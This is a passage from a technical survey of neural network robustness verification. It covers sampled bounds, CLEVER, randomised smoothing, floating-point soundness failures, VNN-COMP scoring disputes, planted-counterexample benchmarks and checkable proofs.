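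The confidence guaranteed for the whole network, 1 − 2mp, also falls as the number of units m grows. With p = 0.01, the margins averaged 8.3% of the sampled limits on six MNIST networks. Marzari and colleagues describe this as at least 99% confidence, but with 1,024 units, 1 − 2mp is far below zero and guarantees nothing. To reach 99% for the whole network, p would have to be about 2,000 times smaller. The formula would then make the margins about 2,000 times larger, and the limits would be too loose to be useful. Marzari and colleagues state that they kept 1 − 2mp at 0.99 or above in the certification experiments, but it is hard to see how they could achieve the gains they report with margins that large.

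When PT-LiRPA runs inside branch and bound, it also samples new limits for every case, but the stated confidence covers only one set of limits. For that confidence to hold across a search with 1,000 cases, p would need to be another 1,000 times smaller.

### What PT-LiRPA gained

With 350,000 samples, PT-LiRPA certified average radii 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as those from CROWN, the basic form of linear bound propagation, on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On one MNIST network, the radius rose from 0.031 to 0.067. Each average comes from ten images. The radii were also up to 3.3 times as large as PROVEN's, but PROVEN's radii have a different meaning because PROVEN limits how often random noise causes a violation.

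The best evidence that the sampled limits work in practice is a comparison with exact ranges for one MNIST image. For all ten class scores, the range from PT-LiRPA contained the exact range and was narrower than the range from ordinary bound propagation. For the first class, the exact range was −17.26 to −15.49, PT-LiRPA gave −17.44 to −15.38, and ordinary bound propagation gave −17.77 to −15.20.

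Marzari and colleagues report a sampling time of at most 0.004 seconds per set of limits. This figure probably excludes most of the computation, because running 350,000 inputs through their larger CIFAR-10 network takes more than six trillion multiplications. The total time for that network rose from 26 to 82 seconds, which they attribute to the longer search for a larger radius.

They also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022 and 2023.

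| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: safe / violated / undecided | Time | With PT-LiRPA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 s | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 s |
| TLL | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 s | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 s | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 s | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 s |

With sampled limits, the tool reports eight more instances as safe and runs much faster on the two image benchmarks. Nobody has an exact answer for those eight. The 24 violated instances provide little evidence of how often the sampled limits produce false proofs, because the tool runs a PGD attack first and uses the sampled limits only on instances where the attack fails.

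## Statistical guarantees against a worst-case attacker

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random, so a bound on the violation probability does not bound how often the attacker succeeds. For a linear classifier, we can calculate by hand how much the violation probability and the attacker's success rate can differ.

### A classifier that noise almost never fools

Take an image with 784 pixels and a perturbation set with L∞ radius ε. The violation score is a weighted sum of the pixel changes uᵢ minus a threshold, and all the weights have size 1. Their signs don't matter for the argument, so let them all be positive:

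s = u₁ + u₂ + … + u₇₈₄ − 392ε.

An attacker who raises every pixel by ε/2 brings s to zero, which counts as a violation. No smaller L∞ change is enough, so the maximum safe radius is ε/2, half the permitted change.

Under uniform noise, each uᵢ is as likely to lower the sum as to raise it, and most of the changes cancel. The sum has a standard deviation of about 16ε, so a violation requires a sum more than 24 standard deviations above the mean.

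A Chernoff bound turns this into a proven limit. For any λ > 0, the quantity exp(λs) is at least 1 at every violation and positive everywhere else, so its average is at least the violation probability. Because the pixels are independent, this average is a product:

violation probability ≤ exp(−392λε) × (average of exp(λu))⁷⁸⁴.

For u uniform between −ε and ε, the average of exp(λu) is sinh(λε)/(λε). Comparing power series term by term shows that this never exceeds exp(λ²ε²/6). The total exponent is then at most −392λε + 784λ²ε²/6, which is lowest at λε = 3/2. There it equals −588 + 294, so

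violation probability ≤ exp(−3 · 784/8) = exp(−294), or about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁸.

In their MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any estimate below exp(−250) as zero. With that floor, multi-level splitting would return zero for this classifier even with perfect sampling, although an attacker needs only half the permitted change to fool the classifier.

The gap widens as the number of input values grows. If an attacker must change each of n values by a fraction f of the permitted amount to cause a violation, the same derivation bounds the violation probability by exp(−3nf²/2). For 150,528 values and f = 1/30, the probability is below exp(−250).

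### Where inputs arise by chance

The same figure also supports average-case measures. If independent noise of this kind is the only disturbance, a trillion cameras each classifying a trillion images per second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never produce an error. An exact verifier would still report a violation, but rejecting the classifier for that reason would only protect against errors that someone causes.

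However, the argument depends heavily on how the disturbances are correlated across pixels. Suppose that a change in lighting shifts all 784 pixels by the same random amount, uniform between −ε and ε. The classifier then fails whenever the shift is at least ε/2, so the violation probability rises from about 10⁻¹²⁸ to 1/4, even though the perturbation set and the distribution for each pixel are unchanged. A tester who wants an average-case figure for fog, glare or a dirty lens therefore has to sample realistic images of them, since independent pixel noise gives almost no information about such disturbances.

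### Estimating the safe radius from gradients

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) uses random samples to estimate the distance to the nearest violation rather than the frequency of violations. Weng, Zhang and colleagues designed it for networks too large for exact verifiers (*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2018).

The method starts from the bound used in Lipschitz certificates. If m is the margin over one wrong class at x₀, and L is the steepest slope of that margin anywhere within distance R of x₀, then the lower bound is the smaller of m/L and R. The slope is the length of the gradient for L2 distances and the sum of the gradient's absolute entries for L∞ distances.

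Finding the true L is infeasible on a large network, so CLEVER estimates it. In the experiments, it drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computed the gradient at each point and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. According to extreme value theory, if the distribution of such maxima settles into a stable shape as the batches grow, that shape belongs to one of three families. CLEVER fits a distribution from the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit, and uses the fitted limit as its estimate of L. It repeats this for each wrong class and reports the smallest resulting robustness estimate.

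CLEVER gives the true radius for the example network with c = 1.8. The L∞ slope is 2 wherever at least one unit is active, so every batch has a maximum slope of 2 and the score is 1.8/2 = 0.9.

On larger networks, the score is sometimes too high to be a valid lower bound, because attacks find adversarial examples at smaller distances. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, this happened under L2 for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the attacker's target class. The rate was at most 4% on two other ImageNet networks. Under L∞, it was zero on all three. Weng and colleagues note that the Inception-v3 errors were fairly small.

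Their results for smaller networks include larger errors. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average L2 score for the most easily confused class was 0.599, but an attack reached that class at an average distance of 0.262. They also tested whether the reverse Weibull family fitted the sampled maxima, and it did for nearly every image. But this test uses only the sampled gradients, so it cannot reveal a steep region that every sample missed.

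### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make CLEVER's error arbitrarily large. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients don't help find them. His counterexample places a staircase function in front of a network to round each input up to the next multiple of 1/255. The rounding hardly affects the outputs, but the combined function is flat between the jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

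If this staircase were placed in front of the example network with c = 1.8, every sampled gradient would be zero, so CLEVER would treat the score as constant and return R, the highest value it can give. But the nearest violations would still begin just beyond x₁ = 229/255, at a distance of about 0.898.

CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, 512,000 samples from the two-input network have only about a 0.1% chance of including a point on a ramp. He says that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. He adds that rounding on a computer turns every function that isn't constant into a staircase, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this makes the estimate wrong.

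Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had built the tool for designers who know every step of their own network. CLEVER calculates gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, so it does not have to measure tiny differences between outputs. Its random points also tend to fall outside masking confined to a small area around x₀. For a staircase, they run the rounding step normally but compute the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged.

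They tested this with 100 images on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. Reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 before classification lowered the average L2 score for the runner-up class from 0.142 to 0.102, and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.115, so neither form of masking had inflated the scores.

The reply deals with masking that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already allowed that reasonable estimates might be possible in that case. It does not help with masking that nobody has noticed. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), suspected masking is usually confirmed by designing a stronger attack for the particular network, which takes time, and it is often not obvious how to do it.

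The corrected score also applies only to the network after the rounding step, not to the complete system. At 3 bits, each rounding step is 32 grey levels, so changing one pixel by a single grey level can move the rounded image by 32/255, or about 0.125 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. This is more than the average score of 0.102, so even a perfect estimate of L would not make the score a lower bound for the complete system.

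A CLEVER score can help rank networks for closer study. A score far below the distance at which an attack succeeded may mean that a stronger attack exists. But the score cannot show, even at a stated confidence level, that no adversarial example lies within a given radius, because there is no bound on how often the fitted L falls below the true L.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a worst-case guarantee from random samples by changing the classifier. They start with any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f outputs most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value:

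g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

Suppose that at x₀ the winning class A has probability p, with p above 1/2. Then g returns A at every input within L2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x₀. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 the radius is 1.28σ, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.33σ. If the runner-up class is known to have probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is larger whenever q is below 1 − p.

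The proof uses the worst base classifier consistent with p. If an attacker moves the input by δ, the noisy inputs come from a Gaussian cloud centred on x₀ + δ instead of x₀. Among all classifiers that return A on a share p of the original cloud, the worst is the one that returns A least often on the shifted cloud. It returns A on the points that are most likely under the original cloud relative to the shifted one. This likelihood ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It returns A up to a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x₀ in that direction and another class beyond it.

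Moving the cloud by δ brings its centre closer to this boundary by the length of δ. The probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

The theorem does not require the base classifier to have a small Lipschitz constant or any particular structure. The radius R is also the largest that can be guaranteed without further information, because the worst-case classifier's vote changes just beyond it.

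Smoothing the linear classifier with 784 pixels recovers the distance that uniform sampling could not detect. With σ = 14ε, the boundary lies one standard deviation away, so the original label wins 84.1% of the votes and the certified L2 radius is 14ε. An L∞ change of r can have an L2 length of at most 28r, because √784 = 28. The certificate therefore covers every L∞ change below ε/2, which is exactly the size an attacker needs.

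### From votes to a radius

For a neural network nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues' CERTIFY procedure replaces it with a lower confidence limit:

1. Choose σ, the number of samples n and a failure rate α.
2. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x₀, such as 100, and pick the most common class as A.
3. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how many receive the label A.
4. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on p at confidence 1 − α.
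5. If the limit is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses new samples because choosing A from the same samples would bias the count in its favour.

The failure rate α applies only to the random sampling of noise. If the limit on p is correct, g returns A at every point within the radius, including any point an attacker might choose.

If all 100,000 samples agree at α = 0.001, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.999931, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. More samples add little:

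| Samples, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

CERTIFY cannot return a radius above these limits, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label. If 99,000 of 100,000 samples agree, the radius is 2.29σ, slightly below the 2.33σ that an exact p of 0.99 would give. Sampling error therefore matters most for the images with the largest radii.

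Cohen and colleagues considered using Webb and colleagues' multi-level splitting method to measure values of p this close to 1, but decided against it because it "appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees".

### Which classifier the certificate covers

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f. For the example network with c = 1.8, we now allow inputs outside the square, because Gaussian noise can move them there. With σ = 0.5, f assigns the original label to 96.0% of noisy copies of the origin, and the certified L2 radius of g is 0.875. The true radius of g is about 0.89, slightly smaller than the 0.9 of f.

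Suppose the network also misclassifies every input in a small disc of radius 0.01, centred 0.1 from the origin. The original network's maximum safe radius drops from 0.9 to 0.09. The disc receives about 0.02% of the noise, so the certified radius barely changes, from 0.875 to 0.874. That radius is correct for the vote, but anyone who deployed the original network instead would be open to an attack at about a tenth of the certified distance.

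The deployed system therefore has to take the vote for every input. The PREDICT procedure does this with fewer samples than CERTIFY, and it abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples.

An attacker can still exploit PREDICT's randomness. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave the right class only slightly ahead, which makes PREDICT abstain often. PREDICT can also return a class other than the one g predicts with probability up to α, so an attacker who can repeat a query thousands of times may eventually get a wrong answer.

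### Making the base classifier tolerate noise

The radius grows with σ only if f still classifies the noisy images correctly. Ordinary networks usually don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise also hides detail that is useful for classification. On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

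Later work puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and treats the two together as f, so the theorem applies without change. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, work well as denoisers, and a single denoising step is enough. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that errors in the estimated noise make the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. They search for noise that produces especially harmful errors and train the classifier on the resulting images.

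The table compares their certified accuracy, the share of test images both correctly labelled and certified at the stated radius, with the 2019 results.

| Images | L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 69.6% |
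| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 32% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 46.6% |

The 2025 ImageNet results come from only 100 images. At a radius of 1.0, the 95% interval around 64% runs from about 54% to 73%. The improvement over 2019 is too large to be chance. Hedayatnia and colleagues also report a lead of five percentage points over an earlier diffusion method, but 100 images are too few to establish that lead firmly. On CIFAR-10, the denoiser helps mostly at larger radii. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, still does better at a radius of 0.25, with 74.9%.

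Their ImageNet accuracy falls from 56% at a radius of 1.5 to 40% at 2.0, partly because of the number of samples. They used 10,000, which can certify a radius of at most 3.20σ. That limit is 1.6 for σ = 0.5, so every certificate at radius 2.0 has to come from the model with σ = 1, which is less accurate on unattacked images (68% compared with 79%).

A single σ is thus a compromise between images that need little noise and images that tolerate a lot. Choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, because an attacker might change the image so that the system picks a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. The method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certifies that choice too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and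 the two failure rates are added. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5 to 1.0 was 15.6% to 20.0% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise by image. Inference took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

Despite these gains, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes smoothing as certifying only against small attacks while lowering accuracy on legitimate inputs.

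### The price of a certificate

With 100,000 samples, Cohen and colleagues' certificates took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 ImageNet test images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a tenth as many samples, but each one passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million.

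Several 2026 proposals try to avoid most of this sampling. RRISE develops a surrogate that estimates the radius of a new image without many runs of the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers proxy certificates that need less computation and have marginal guarantees, which limit the average error rate over inputs but not the error rate for each input. However, the theorem requires a lower bound on p for the image being certified. If a surrogate overestimates p, the radius can be too large, so a certificate for one image also requires a bound on the surrogate's error.

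*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports nearly tenfold faster certification and much higher certified accuracy. For L1 perturbations on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, its reported certified accuracy falls from 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at 3.0, while that of an earlier sampling method falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. A real network is not linear over the whole range of the noise, so these figures need an independent check by sampling before anyone relies on them as certificates.

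Lipschitz networks do not need sampling. For their detailed comparisons at an L2 radius of 1, the usual benchmark for smoothing, Hu and colleagues used a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes to save computation. Those results are therefore not directly comparable with smoothing results on all 1,000 classes.

### Why L∞ is harder in high dimensions

An L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√n, where n is the number of input values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, √n is 388, so an L2 radius of 3 protects against changes of only about two grey levels per value. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 12.2.

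For CIFAR-10, √n is 55, and an L∞ radius of 2/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.43. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6% of images at an L2 radius of 0.25 and 62.8% at 0.5. These rates are close to the 60% to 66% that α,β-CROWN certified at 2/255 in Kaulen's experiment, though the comparison is rough because the networks and test images differ. At 8/255, smoothing would need an L2 radius of 1.74, well beyond the largest radius in the table for CIFAR-10.

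With Gaussian noise, no proof that uses only the class probabilities can certify an L∞ radius larger than R/√n, where R is the certified L2 radius and n is the input dimension. Cohen and colleagues show that for every perturbation with an L2 norm above R, some base classifier with the same probabilities makes the smoothed label change. Any L∞ ball with a radius above R/√n contains such perturbations, because its corners are more than R from its center in L2 distance.

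Changing the shape of the noise does not remove the dependence on √n either. Suppose the noise is independent across the n input values, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the base classifier returns A if the changes from x₀ add up to at most 3σ√n. By Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity falls far to one side of its mean, A receives at least 90% of the votes at x₀. An attacker who raises every value by slightly more than 4σ/√n increases the total by more than 4σ√n, leaving A with less than half of the votes. A vote share of 90% therefore cannot certify an L∞ radius above 4σ/√n. Certifying a radius of 8/255 on an ImageNet image at that vote share would require σ to be at least 3, three times the full range of brightness.

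*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that the simple conversion from L2 achieves state-of-the-art certified L∞ robustness among smoothing methods.

Dimension has a milder effect when extra pixels only repeat information. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging blocks of 16 pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by 4, so σ can be four times as high for the larger image. The certified L2 radius then grows fourfold, but the L∞ radius stays about the same because it equals the L2 radius divided by √n, which is also four times as large.

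## Checking whether a certificate can be trusted

A certificate can be wrong even when its method is correct. The proofs for most methods assume exact arithmetic and a network that matches its formula. In practice, the program that issues the certificate may have bugs, the device that runs the network rounds its numbers, and other software prepares the inputs. An auditor has to check all of this, as well as faults in how the method was used, such as a Lipschitz constant that is too small, a sampler that never reaches some violations, or a test repeated until it passes.

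### How rounding can create a violation

Networks usually compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which hold about seven significant digits. The gap between neighbouring float32 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.0000001 near 1 to 1 near ten million.

The example network with c = 1.8 has a maximum safe radius of 0.9, so every input within L∞ distance 0.8 of the origin is safe. Suppose one layer adds 10,000,000 to h₁ + h₂ and the next subtracts it again. This changes nothing in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would still prove that these inputs are safe. But at (0.8, 0) the sum is 10,000,001.6, which float32 rounds to 10,000,002. After the subtraction, the result is 2 instead of 1.6, so s is 0.2 instead of −0.2. The true safe radius of the deployed network is 0.75.

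If the software combines the two constants before adding h₁ + h₂, they cancel and the violation disappears. It also disappears in 64-bit arithmetic (float64), which holds about 16 digits. The same weights can therefore be safe on one device and unsafe on another.

Direct sampling avoids this problem if the tester runs the deployed system itself, because the sampled outputs already include the rounding.

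### Attacks on verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that floating-point errors can make real verifiers give false certificates. To attack MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, they adjusted the brightness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the nearest adversarial example lay almost exactly at the edge of the perturbation set. MIPVerify then ruled out any adversarial example in the set, but the network misclassified an input inside it when run in PyTorch. To get a false result from CROWN, whose bounds are looser, they also had to change the network.

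Their starting images were artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radii of unaltered test images. Rounding in the certifier's own calculations had made the radii slightly too large. Interval arithmetic prevents this by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose actual robustness differed from what an exact verifier computed. These networks contained a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger in the input. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues instead used features of the computing environment as the trigger, such as the order of additions or numerical precision. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Their result shows that using interval arithmetic in the verifier is not enough, because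 bounds that contain the exact output may not contain the output a particular device computes.

### What it costs to allow for rounding

Murray tested whether Lipschitz certificates are conservative enough to remain valid despite rounding errors. The certifier computed in exact fractions and had a machine-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumed that the network also ran in exact arithmetic. On three ordinary float32 networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search over 8-bit images found none at the radii normally used for these networks.

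Murray then altered the networks so that large intermediate values cancelled, as in the example with ten million. This lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within the certified radius that the network labelled differently. An exact-arithmetic certificate is therefore much weaker evidence when someone untrusted supplied the weights.

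Murray's repair requires a larger margin, which must exceed the Lipschitz constant times the radius plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere in the perturbation set. Measuring how far the float32 outputs differ from those of a float64 run can tighten that bound. The table shows the percentage of test images certified on the unaltered networks and the number of false certificates found on the altered ones.

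| Network | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements | False certificates after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 370 |

The repaired certifier issued no certificates for the altered networks at these radii. The repair did not reduce the number of certificates for float64 networks, but it eliminated all of them for 16-bit networks. Someone who certifies a network in exact arithmetic and deploys it in 16 bits therefore cannot rely on this method to account for the difference in arithmetic.

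Other tools give up more for the same protection. ERAN, which also allows for rounding, certified at most 0.02% of images on four of five networks in its float32 mode. Some program verifiers analyse the network's C code with its actual arithmetic, but Murray notes that the networks in a benchmark for them have at most 170,000 parameters and that they solve few of its instances. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV all assume exact arithmetic. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes changing the hardware instead, so that it computes closer to exact real numbers, but this work is still exploratory.

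### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also assumes exact arithmetic. Its theorem relies on continuous Gaussian noise, under which any noisy input could have come from x₀ or from a nearby point. In floating-point arithmetic, x₀ plus noise can take only certain values, and a neighbouring input plus noise can take different ones. A base classifier could use these differences to partly recover the original input.

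*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives a case in which smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8. It also presents false certificates for CIFAR-10. Taking more samples would not fix this, because the confidence level covers only the random variation in the votes, not floating-point error.

Their repair adds essentially no computing time for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as 8-bit images, and assumes only a source of fair coin flips. On the image classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates were very similar to the ordinary ones, so there is little reason to leave the repair out.

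### Disputed verdicts in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP's organisers can deduct 150 points for a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample. In 2025 they counted 62 incorrect results. An alternative ranking by Kaulen and colleagues accepted near misses of up to 0.000001 as counterexamples, which raised the total to 495, mainly because of SobolBox. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

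Some of the 433 proofs that the second rule newly counted as wrong may have been correct. The example network with c = 2.0000005 has no violation, because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, but under the relaxed rule (1, 0) counts as a counterexample and overturns a valid proof. Ladner and colleagues give this reason for changing the rule in 2026.

The organisers now run each counterexample in a fixed software environment, and the input must lie exactly within the permitted limits. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample invalidates any claimed proof of the same property. If the output misses those conditions by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earns full points, but the counterexample does not invalidate a proof. A result can therefore earn points without being correct. For c = 2.00005, one tool could earn 10 points for a correct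 proof while another earns 10 for wrongly reporting a violation at (1, 0).

The 2026 report lists 1,135 incorrect results, including missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of them. Agate received no credit for any violation, so many of its errors may be missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Nnenum had 58 incorrect results, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had none, but this means only that nobody refuted their results.

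### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

In 2023, the verifier Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built to expose such errors by hiding known counterexamples in small networks.

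One benchmark tests verifiers on networks with known counterexamples. Each network was trained to misclassify a chosen input near the edge of each perturbation set while staying robust elsewhere. The benchmark includes only the counterexamples missed by both AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, which left 206 across 26 networks. A verifier that claims to prove robustness for any of these instances is wrong.

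The table shows the networks with false proofs. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, it gives the results when the tools split on the network's units.

| Network | Input values | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh units | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
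| Vision transformer | 25 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Not supported |
| Vision transformer | 75 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use the library auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each block of neighbouring values with their mean. The library assumed that the distance from one block to the next always equals the block's width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when this was false. The developers have since fixed the error. Nobody has established the exact cause of Marabou's false proofs.

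Agreement between two tools is therefore weak confirmation if they share a library. The zeros in the table also don't prove that a tool is sound, because each tool had 100 seconds per instance and could not make a false claim on an instance where it ran out of time. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved only 25% of the instances without a planted counterexample, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

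Developers can also test a verifier's internal bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds it has computed. If it had bounded h₁ by 1.5 on the square, a single run at (1, 1), where h₁ = 2, would reveal the error. ACT still had 10 incorrect results in 2026, so the check does not catch every error.

### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are too large and complicated to prove their code correct in practice. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends that a verifier instead output a proof that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can examine. Users then need to trust only the checker.

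*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits. Each final case comes with a list of multipliers that turns its constraints into a contradiction. In the example network with c = 2.5, the case with both units active contains

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1, h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5.

The multipliers are 1 for each equation and 2 for x₁ ≤ 1. Adding the equations gives h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, and doubling the limit on x₁ gives 2x₁ ≤ 2. Combined with the last constraint, these give 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible, so no violation exists in this case. The checker repeats the addition for every final case and confirms that the cases cover the whole square. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

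This proof has three final cases, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Storing the proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

The checker can have faults too. Marabou's built-in proof checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect its results. Researchers therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a language that allows precise arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. It adds that tools with probabilistic guarantees still lack checkable proofs, and that producing such proofs would require formal libraries for probability theory.

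The scope of a formal proof also needs checking. In Murray's work, the machine-checked proof covers the theory, but the certificates come from a separate Python implementation that has no such proof.

### When the certificate describes a different system

A correct proof is of little use if it concerns the wrong network or the wrong inputs. Preprocessing often causes confusion about which inputs a certificate covers. Image software often subtracts an average brightness and divides by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 measured after this step covers changes of only 2/255 in the original image. Resizing and compression can alter the perturbation set in more complicated ways. The safest approach is to include the preprocessing in the network under test, so that the certificate covers changes to the input that an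 attacker or a camera controls.

An error in the property can make almost any network appear safe. If a property file for a ten-label classifier joins the nine possible violations with "and" instead of "or", a violation requires all nine wrong labels to score at least as high as the right one. This happens much less often, so the verifier may correctly prove a useless statement.

Two tools may also interpret the same file differently. Ladner and colleagues report that the older VNN-LIB format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and comes with standard parsing software.

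A certificate also no longer applies after the model changes. Quantisation, for example, stores weights with fewer digits to save memory. The example network is safe with c = 2.01, but if quantisation allows only multiples of 1/16, c becomes 2 and the whole right-hand side of the square violates the property. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* cites evidence that verifiers built for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones. Further training and pruning (removing connections) also change the model, so they require a new certificate.

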